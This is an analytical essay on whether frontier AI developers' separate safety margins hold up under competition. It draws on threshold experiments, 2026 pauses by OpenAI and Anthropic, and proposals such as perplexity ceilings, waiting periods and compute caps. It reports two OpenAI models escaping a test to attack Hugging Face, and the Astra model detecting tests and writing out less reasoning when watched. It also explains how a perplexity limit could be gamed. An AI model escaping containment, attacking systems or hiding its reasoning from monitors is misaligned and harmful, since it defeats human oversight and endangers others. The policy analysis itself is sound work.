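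In two further sets of ten groups, the players learned halfway through that the threshold lay in a narrower range. A range of $84 to $156 made little difference, but a range of $108 to $132 raised contributions to $124 and the average chance of success to 61%, although with so few groups the higher chance of success could be due to luck. Reaching $132 would have made these groups completely safe for only $2 more per person than the $120 they were aiming for. Only two of the ten groups reached it, while the others aimed near the middle of the range and left themselves little or no safety margin.

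### A cautious majority is not enough

The players' chips in these games are added together, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one, but nobody can make up for a developer that goes too far at an AI frontier. An experiment with smaller groups better shows how easily a few people can undo the caution of the rest.

In *Collective Dangerous Behavior* (2013), Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues had 138 students at the University of Bern play ten rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. Each player claimed part of a resource that held either 6 or 12 units, and if the three claims added up to more than it held, nobody got anything. Players knew the probability of 12 units, which was 100%, 70%, 50% or 30% depending on the session. A cautious group would claim 6 in total, or 2 each, while a dangerous one would claim 12, or 4 each, and get nothing if the resource held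 only 6.

None of the 240 group results at 70% and 50% was a cautious equilibrium. At 70%, that isn't necessarily a mistake, because the dangerous plan of claiming 4 units is worth 2.8 on average, while the cautious plan guarantees 2. At 50%, the two plans have the same average value. The 30% sessions are the clearest test because the dangerous plan is worth only 1.2 units on average, yet only 16 of their 110 group results were cautious equilibria.

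Most players were moderately averse to risk, but their degree of risk aversion had no detectable effect on whether they made the cautious claim. Their expectations of one another did have an effect. In the 30% sessions, players expected their two partners to claim more than 6 between them nearly two-thirds of the time. If the partners do claim that much, claiming 2 can't keep the group within the safe amount. Expecting high claims made a player about 36 percentage points less likely to make the cautious claim. The later published version, *Collective risk-taking in the commons* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2019), reports that groups had most trouble coordinating when the chance of the larger amount was neither high nor low.

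In the same 30% sessions, 160 of the 330 individual claims, or nearly half, were for exactly 2, the cautious choice. But a group of three reaches a cautious equilibrium only if all three members make that choice. If cautious players were spread among the groups at random, this would happen about 11% of the time, close to the 15% of groups that actually did reach one. In groups of five, it would happen less than 3% of the time.

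### What talking changes

The Bern players apparently could not talk to each other, and Diekert suggests that this may explain why they so seldom managed to be cautious. In both of Barrett and Dannenberg's studies, each player proposed a group target and pledged an amount before buying any chips, though neither was binding. The groups that knew the threshold used these messages to coordinate. More than four-fifths of their members proposed exactly 150, and nearly everyone bought at least as much as they had pledged. Two of these groups failed, each because one member bought far less than promised.

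When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, players made bigger promises and kept them less often. On average, they proposed a group total of 166 chips and pledged about 158, but bought only 77. In a questionnaire, they described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Talking had helped players when contributing was already in their interest, but it couldn't make contributing worthwhile for each of them.

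All the groups in those studies could send messages, so the studies don't show what would have happened without them. An earlier experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, compared groups with and without messages. The threshold was known, and the computer made the players unequal by forcing three members of each group to contribute heavily in the opening rounds and three to contribute nothing. Without messages, the members who had kept their money went on contributing much less. When players could exchange non-binding pledges, groups avoided the loss much more often, because the richer members could signal that they would make up the difference and the poorer ones believed them.

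Companies' public promises may work in a similar way. A pledge to stay below a capability level that everyone recognises as dangerous could help developers coordinate, but if no one knows where that level is, promising to be careful near it gives each developer more room to do less than it promised. Agreements with ways to check or enforce them would change those incentives.

### From students to companies

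Experiments with students playing for small sums can't show how often AI companies would cross a danger threshold. The difference in behaviour between known and uncertain thresholds is better evidence than any one failure rate, because a model predicted where behaviour would change and experiments in two countries found the same general pattern.

In some ways, companies should find restraint easier than the experiments' participants did. The Magdeburg students were anonymous and chose only once, while the leading AI developers know one another and can see many of one another's releases. The Australian groups, who could watch each other for ten rounds, contributed much more than self-interested players would be expected to. Companies can also hire experts to study the danger, though this helps only if the experts greatly reduce the uncertainty.

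Other differences make restraint harder. A student who bought chips paid for them but didn't fall behind anyone, whereas a company that holds back may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't. The experimenters also told the students the exact range and how likely each value was, but no AI developer has such a range. The literature review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports that groups did better in some studies when they knew the probabilities, while other studies found no significant difference.

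The size of the loss could matter most. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a personal loss of €100 instead of €15 would have made full restraint an equilibrium for any range up to 105 chips wide, which includes the range from 100 to 200. Someone who believes that crossing the danger threshold would kill them has a far greater incentive to stop than any student did. But stopping can cost a leading company billions of dollars, and its executives may disagree about how bad a crossing would be. Whether restraint is an equilibrium for them depends on how they weigh those losses and how narrowly they can locate the threshold.

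## Do frontier AI developers move in this way, and what happens when one slows down?

Separate safety margins mislead most when developers are close together and can each start from the frontier. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that the leading companies are close together, but it is harder to establish how much they build on one another's work.

### Gaps measured in months

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The second estimate is consistent with the research group Epoch AI's finding, reported in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months to that gap because Epoch dates models by their public release, and Anthropic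 and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

Unreleased models also make it hard to rank the American companies. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had not released them when METR described them in November. The table lists them alongside public events at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's release dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company.

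| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July | Finishes training "Model 2" | Two models under test break out and attack another company |
| August | Finishes "Model 3" in August or September | Announces a pause in some training (18 August) |
| September | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Finds that its Astra model meets its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold (1 September) |
| October | Finishes "Model 4" in September or October | |
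| November | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November); announces a delay in pretraining (30 November) | Publishes its log-perplexity figures (22 November) |

Anthropic's two sets of releases came 48 days apart, and OpenAI was preparing Astra for release three weeks before the first of them. When companies are a few months apart and new models arrive this often, a single model could put a different company in the lead. The dates don't show how capable each model was, so they don't prove that the lead changed hands in the autumn. But in October, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June.

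A month's lead also represents more progress than it used to, because Anthropic has lately been progressing at nearly twice its earlier rate, by METR's estimate. METR based the estimate on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. thezvi notes that the estimated speed-up was a factor of about 1.7 without Anthropic's newest internal models and 1.9 with them.

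At 1.9 times the old speed, a three-month lead equals 5.7 months of progress at the earlier rate. The frontier also advances nearly twice as far in any fixed period, so if a warning takes three months to appear, the overshoot is nearly twice as large. These figures are based on benchmark scores for well-specified tasks, and they cover only Anthropic. If its rivals have not sped up as much, its lead is growing.

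### Following the leader, or passing it

Companies borrow from one another in several ways. The best documented is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk reports that the Chinese company Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in one campaign aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Companies can also read published research, hire a rival's staff, or wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments for much less than the leaders paid, and some steal secrets.

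The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies catch up with American ones. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. IFP estimated that this should give them a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. From the scarce evidence on distillation, including experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, IFP estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap that Epoch measured, which lends the estimate some support.

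ChinaTalk prefers to call this borrowing "drafting", after the cyclist who rides close behind another to save effort. Cyclists make a group faster by taking turns at the front, so a rider who only drafts adds no speed. Chinese companies that use American work to stay seven months behind are drafting, so their steps don't move the frontier.

American companies are close enough to one another to take turns advancing the frontier. Each of the leaders has the computing power to add a step once it has caught up, and researchers who change companies, as many have in leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, can bring methods with them. But IFP's estimate concerns China, and doesn't show how much of a gap one American company can close by borrowing from another. If American companies could close half the gap before taking their own steps, the frontier in the five-developer example would move 3.3 units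 a round, a third of its pace when everyone starts from the frontier.

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made it harder for other developers to train on their models' outputs by hiding the models' full reasoning. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's early estimate that its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%, while OpenAI's testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. But a company can still record what a model does when it edits files or runs tests, and those actions are valuable for training another model to write software. Anthropic also expects attackers to find ways around its defences.

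The other change is that AI now contributes most of the acceleration, according to METR. Anthropic's staff get much of that help from models that nobody outside the company can use. The Indian Express reported that employees using the most capable internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though such self-assessments are unreliable. If a company's own unreleased model gives it the best research help, each company depends more on its own last model and less on what others have published. Anthropic evidently still thinks its methods would help rivals, since it redacted much of METR's evidence for that reason.

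So the industry falls between the two extremes. The followers in China mostly draft behind the leaders. The leaders can probably overtake one another, but each must first do much private work, so they gain less from one another than developers would if they all started from the frontier.

### OpenAI's pause in August

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a more advanced, unreleased model, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In early August, OpenAI found signs that another model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework.

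On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release (Tribune, *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI used the time to attack and harden its research systems and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued. Chief executive Sam Altman said the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

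The pause was real but narrow. *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (ARY News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already resumed training under tighter controls when the pause was announced, although much of the work on Astra remained suspended. Altman still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* by 刘 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it was preparing for the model's release.

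Meanwhile, Anthropic finished Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 soon after. Nobody has published a comparison of those models with OpenAI's, so it is unclear which company was ahead. If Anthropic was ahead, OpenAI's pause had no effect on the frontier.

### Six weeks that postpone danger by two or three days

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it (UA.News, 2026, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*).

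The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan's model used, thinks nearly all of the six-week delay will be made up. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the group put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later, about a fifteenth of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

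The estimate assumes that one pretraining run starts late while research and development continue. The company's researchers can keep improving its existing models and finding better training methods, and the postponed run can use whatever they have found by January. The company therefore makes up much of the delay once the run begins. Amodei and Lifland may also be measuring different things, because delaying a particular model by weeks need not delay dangerous capabilities by weeks.

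A smaller restriction has more effect if a company repeats it. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable. Each wait interrupts the loop in which one model helps build the next. In the AI Futures Project's model, keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions, and the forecasters stress how uncertain they are.

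They also leave out most of the competition. The example scenario that Lifland links for waiting periods has a "leading lab" in the United States and a Chinese competitor. If the six-week estimate assumes the same arrangement, it measures how much a leader delays itself when no American rival is close behind. In reality, another company might take the lead, and then the world would gain even less.

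### Who has to slow down for the frontier to slow down

A simple version of the shared-threshold model shows when that happens. Suppose two developers each advance one unit a month from their own last models, and one leads by g months. If the leader stops completely for p months, the arrival of every later capability level is delayed by

the smaller of p and g.

If the leader is two months ahead, a six-week stop delays the frontier by the full six weeks. A six-month stop delays it by only two months, because the follower catches up by then and keeps going. If the follower stops instead, the frontier doesn't slow, however long the stop lasts. A company that isn't the fastest can therefore double its waiting time and widen its own margin without changing the day the group reaches the danger threshold.

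If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic's six-week delay amounts to a complete stop of two or three days, which is shorter than any meaningful lead. By the formula, the world therefore gains those two or three days if Anthropic is ahead and nothing if another company is. Competition would limit the effect of a long stop, but this delay had little effect mainly because research continued during it.

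But if developers take turns at the front, any one of them can slow the frontier by pausing. When one of the five developers in the earlier example sits out a round, the others move the frontier 8 units instead of 10. Borrowing makes separate margins more misleading, but it also means that a company in third place can help by stopping.

When leading developers hold back their models, followers that learn from those models slow down too. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies keeping their models from the public for an extra six months. If learning from those models saves Chinese companies about six months, the delay could slow both sides by about the same amount, and the gap may hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down on its own without necessarily losing its lead. This assumes that American companies act together. If only one of them holds its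 models back, followers can keep learning from the rest. Holding back a finished model also doesn't lower the frontier, which depends on the most capable system that exists, whether or not it is available to the public.

Lifland is less hopeful about what a lead makes possible. In the AI Futures Project's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that. The disagreement is mainly about how much time safety needs, since a lead of seven to nine months leaves plenty of time to harden servers but not enough for a decade of alignment research.

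### What a pause can buy besides time

Amodei's main reply to this kind of arithmetic is that one company's good practices spread to others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the argument, agrees that the effect is real but thinks the practices it spreads are still far from adequate. He adds that a company could set such an example from second place, without pushing the frontier forward.

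There is some evidence for the effect. Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI then promised the same, although Mowshowitz says neither has fully kept the promise. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI all supported Amodei's call in September for a voluntary slowdown. But a developer can support a slowdown without slowing down, and METR was recording Anthropic's doubled pace in the same weeks that Amodei made the call. The order of events in 2026 also doesn't show that OpenAI's August pause led to Anthropic's November delay. OpenAI was reacting to an attack by its own models, while Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision.

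A norm matters here only if it affects the fastest company, which may be under pressure. Yicai reported that some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed with its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, when Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion.

The second reply is that a pause can allow time for better safeguards even if it hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and is replacing outside software with its own. A thief who stole Anthropic's model weights would immediately have its capabilities without its safeguards. Preventing theft therefore protects more than Anthropic's own safety margin,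 whether or not Anthropic leads. This seems to be the strongest case for the November delay, and the two-to-three-day estimate doesn't include this benefit.

Some safeguards may also delay companies less than they fear. OpenAI expects its new monitoring, which should alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, to add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. By IFP's figures, a sixteenfold advantage in computing power amounts to a 13-month lead, or about three and a quarter months per doubling. If the same relationship held within one company, needing 20% more computing for all its work would set it back by less than a month.

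Outsiders can do little to check what a pause achieves. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the training run's original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. This disclosure makes the delay fairly credible, but it doesn't let a rival judge whether copying the delay would be safe.

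### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

Some companies take competitors into account in their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All but Amazon are also among the eight companies that had set conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The same framework could therefore require a company to stop at a threshold but let it relax its safeguards there if a competitor had already passed it.

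OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, was the most detailed. If another developer released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It first had to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, share evidence for its judgement, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if publicly available models with weaker security were at least as capable. Microsoft's and Amazon's wording was vaguer and only implied a comparison with rivals.

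These clauses follow the same reasoning as the shared-threshold model. If the most dangerous system anywhere determines the harm, making a second system safer achieves little. Williams and colleagues show that this holds in practice only if someone who wants to build a weapon knows about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using both. Accidents are different because they tend to increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. Failures of control are also different, because each additional risky system is another chance for something to go wrong.

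Under the clauses, a developer's margin can change because of what its competitors do. Suppose a developer has a model at capability level 70 and estimates that its safeguards would fail at 80, so it reports a margin of 10. A rival then releases an equally capable model whose safeguards would fail at 72. The developer could weaken its own safeguards until they would fail at 73 and still be more protective than its rival. Its margin would fall to 3 even though its model had not advanced.

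If several developers do this, the small increases add up. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of a serious failure, so the chance of at least one failure is 4.9%. If one developer cuts corners and its risk rises to 3%, the group's risk rises to 6.8%. If the other four then let their own risks rise to 2.5%, each can truthfully say it is still safer than the worst developer, but the group's risk is now 12.3%. Most of the increase comes from the four that followed. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warn that the least responsible developer could end up setting the standard for everyone.

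OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so its clause may have changed. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy, which had committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The person who led Anthropic's rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if others didn't make similar ones, but accepts that it had let people believe otherwise.

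Anthropic's present policy makes delay depend on competitors. If the company is about to have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. This matches the formula for a leader's pause, since pausing for longer than the lead does not hold the frontier back any further. With a two-month lead, the policy therefore promises at most about two months of delay.

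Anthropic's second promise is that if every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay until it can. If several companies are nearly level and can't verify one another's safeguards, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a delay. Because companies are a few months apart and their best models are hidden, the clear evidence needed to trigger either promise will often be missing.

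## Which joint limits would restore the margin?

Companies that have nearly equal capabilities and can't verify one another's safeguards could still accept a limit that binds all of them. The limit might set how far the frontier may advance, how soon it may advance again, how much each company may add, or whose estimate of the danger they all use.

### A ceiling for everyone

Suppose five developers agree that for now nobody will build a system above level 10. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between level 0 and level 100, the group's chance of crossing it is at most 10%, however many developers there are and however much they borrow from one another. But the ceiling doesn't make it any safer to build systems up to level 10.

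The rule for raising the ceiling matters as much as where it starts. In the earlier example, safety work moved the threshold outward by 2 units a round, and five developers taking turns outpaced it by 8. If the ceiling starts at level 2 and rises by 2 only after safety work has moved the threshold by 2, the group's total chance of ever crossing the threshold stays at 2%, as it did for the lone developer. This ceiling stops rising if safety work stalls, whereas one raised on fixed dates would keep going up.

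Jakub Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 ties the ceiling to safety in this way. In the post that OpenAI published with its log-perplexity figures, he asks for an industry standard that sets a first limit, with others to follow. The limit would be based on perplexity and other measurements, and the standard would state what developers must achieve before they pass it. For example, they might have to develop a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

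The existing monitors are already becoming less useful. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, testers found that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote out much less reasoning when they told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

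Pachocki thinks a limit could soon become urgent. OpenAI's models went suddenly from modest to groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he considers a similar burst of discoveries in pretraining possible as soon as 2027. He expects AI to speed up alignment and monitoring work too, but probably not by enough. If he is right, capabilities will advance faster than safety work, and a ceiling is most useful under those conditions.

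OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, but nobody has yet specified the details. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times, citing Reuters, adds that he didn't say what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### Can perplexity mark the ceiling?

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of his measure: companies test on different text, perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. The unknown minimum is less of a problem for a ceiling than for a limit on step size, because a ceiling is a single value and doesn't depend on even spacing between values. It becomes a problem again when developers have to decide where to set the next ceiling.

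Google DeepMind researchers also say that a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. In the fullest critique, the AI Futures Project's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version of the limit in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think a neutral body could assemble a shared test set fairly easily, and they worry more about cheating.

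A company could make a strong model score badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that appears in the test. An auditor would spot that immediately, but smaller distortions are easy to construct. If OpenAI's logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model whose true log-perplexity is 0.70 would score 0.76 if its developer reserved about 6% of the probability in every prediction for a dummy token that never occurs. Deleting the token would restore the better score.

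Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by giving a model extra training to see whether hidden abilities emerge. But Larsen and colleagues point out that cheating may be hard to tell from ordinary research. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train on an objective other than predicting the next token, and either change could make its scores misleading.

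A perplexity limit also leaves one way for capabilities to keep rising. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably help build smarter ones without any fall in perplexity. In terms of the earlier examples, the limit would cap only one ingredient of the capability level.

Progress can also build up unused beneath a ceiling. Suppose a ceiling holds the frontier at level 50 for five rounds, and in each round a developer discovers methods worth 2 more units. When the ceiling lifts, the frontier can jump from 50 to 60 and overshoot by up to 10 units, whereas 2-unit steps could overshoot by at most 2. Someone who stole the methods, or a company that broke the agreement, could make the same jump while the ceiling was still in force. Larsen and colleagues would therefore favour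 the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. Developers could limit the overshoot by raising the ceiling in small stages.

They conclude that the limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing down. Even a limit with loopholes would delay development, and they hope that companies that have accepted one standard would then improve it. This seems fair if a third party judges compliance, but if each company judged its own, it would be tempted to use many loopholes besides the dummy token.

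Amodei prefers a limit based on what models can do. Under his plan, reported in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the government could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values. A capability limit would cover progress after pretraining, but someone would have to judge whether the safety improvements are adequate. Larsen and colleagues think a numerical score is harder to game than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

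### One clock or five

An agreement or law requiring each developer to wait long enough for its own step to show harm would change nothing. The five developers who took turns stepping 2 units already waited that long, and the frontier still moved 10 units before the first warning.

Now suppose that after any developer steps beyond the frontier, nobody may go further until the waiting time has passed. The frontier then moves 2 units per waiting time. The chance of crossing the threshold in the first round falls from 10% to 2%, and the overshoot can't exceed 2 units. With a single shared threshold, the other developers can build systems up to the new frontier without adding to the danger, and all five could even take each step together.

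Separate clocks could work as well as a shared one only if each developer waited five times as long and they spaced their steps evenly. Without a schedule, all five might step within a week of one another, moving the frontier 10 units, and then all wait.

The waiting periods now under discussion would run separately for each developer. Amodei recommends that, after training a significantly more capable model, a company observe an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a wait that begins when a developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer may then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90.

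Neither rule stops a rival from taking its next step immediately. Even the company that is waiting may train its next model with help from older ones. annawang chose not to block training, because a block would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and would let unused methods pile up. These waits therefore slow the research behind the next step, but the frontier can still advance before anyone has finished looking for problems.

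The filing system could still support a shared clock. If every company sent its hashes to one auditor, the auditor would know when each had a new model, including unreleased models that rivals can't see. The auditor would also need a test that compared models across companies, to tell which models had advanced the frontier.

How long the clock should run depends on how quickly problems come to light. If half of crossings cause visible harm within six months, as assumed earlier, only about 5% would do so within 14 days, 20% within 60 days and 29% within 90. Testers who deliberately look for problems should find them sooner, provided that the model doesn't recognise the tests.

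### What 60 days would buy

Waiting before using a new AI model for research slows progress somewhat. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay using the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days.

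The effect is small because research continues with the best model that has finished its wait, and that model is only slightly behind the newest one. Suppose the pace of research would double every year as better models came into use. Researchers limited to models at least 60 days old would still work at about 89% of full speed, and with a 14-day limit they would work at about 97%. The total delay can exceed a single wait because slower research also delays every later model.

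The AI Futures Project's simulation gave similar results. Lifland reports that a 60-to-90-day wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The simulation generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. Both estimates come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement only weakly confirms them.

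A variant of the AI Futures model in *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) separates research whose results are easy to check from research whose value shows only in real use. If AI gets better at judging both kinds equally fast, the model predicts that nearly all white-collar work will be automated in June 2027. If AI improves much more slowly at judging the second kind, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one assumption therefore shifts the date by 20 months, nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, so their comparison between a long wait and a short one is more trustworthy than the estimated delay for either.

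Critics find Anthropic's 14-day wait inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared Amodei's pacing plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After learning the length of the wait, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

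A wait is hard to check because Anthropic exempts safety research from it. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which work counts as safety, and that outsiders can't see what it does during the 14 days. Some work serves both safety and other purposes, as OpenAI's training of models to remember their instructions did. The start date would be easy to check, but an auditor would also have to read logs of what staff used the new model for.

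### Dividing up the pace

Developers could also divide one developer's pace among themselves. If five developers take turns stepping from the frontier, steps of 0.4 units each move it 2 units a round, as far as one developer taking steps of 2. The group's chance of crossing in the first round is 2%, and each developer's step has about a 0.4% chance. Because the five steps total 2 units, the overshoot can't exceed 2 units, even if no developer monitors the others' timing.

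Dividing by five is too strict if developers can't fully catch up with one another. When each closes a share c of the gap to the frontier before adding its own step, the formula from the turn-taking example gives a permitted step of

2 − 1.6c.

| Share of the gap that each developer closes first | Step that keeps the frontier at 2 units a round |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 |
| Half | 1.2 |
| Nine-tenths | 0.56 |
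| All | 0.4 |

Nobody has measured c for the leading American companies. If they adopted steps of 0.4 but closed only half the gap, the frontier would move 0.67 units a round, a third of the intended pace. Some people would welcome the extra margin, while others would consider the slower pace a needless loss.

No auditor can measure a step of 0.4 units of capability, so a practical budget has to limit an input to research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company spend no more than 15% of its computing power on making models more capable. In their illustrative example, a company starts at 64% and uses only 19% to serve customers. The freed computing power would go to customers, safety research and safeguards. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by a year, though they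 are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

A cap like this is easier to check than a waiting period. The company would log every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used and the person responsible. It would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, convert them to a common unit, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capability research, which would remove one of the loopholes in a 14-day wait but would also restrict some useful safety work. A company could still cheat by hiding chips or mislabelling jobs.

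The estimate of a year is roughly plausible. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research computing by a factor of about 4.3. The Institute for Progress estimates that sixteen times as much computing power is worth 13 months, which implies that the cut would set a company back about seven months. The AI Futures Project's figure may be higher because slower research also means weaker AI assistants for later research.

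But the cap limits only the share of its own computing power that each company can use for capability research, so the industry's total can still grow. A company that bought twice as many chips could do twice as much of this research, and each new company would add its own 15%. If computing power grows by about 180% a year, as the AI Futures model assumes, then after about 17 months the permitted 15% would equal 64% of a company's current computing power. A true joint budget would fix the total and divide it among companies, so each new company would reduce the others' allowances. Amodei opposes caps on computing power and prefers capability thresholds, while Lifland takes the opposite view.

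### Pooling what developers know

The limits described so far restrain steps that developers would otherwise take. When developers disagree about where danger begins, they can reduce the disagreement by sharing their estimates.

The five developers who disagreed put the threshold at 75, 78, 79, 82 and 86, and the most optimistic took the frontier to 78, 8 units below its own estimate. If they average their estimates and all stop 8 units below the average of 80, nobody goes beyond 72. The highest estimate alone no longer determines how far the frontier goes, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The table shows the chance that at least one developer crosses the threshold with the same 8-unit margins, for different correlations between the developers' errors.

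| Correlation between errors | Each uses its own estimate | All use the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | 0.0004% |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

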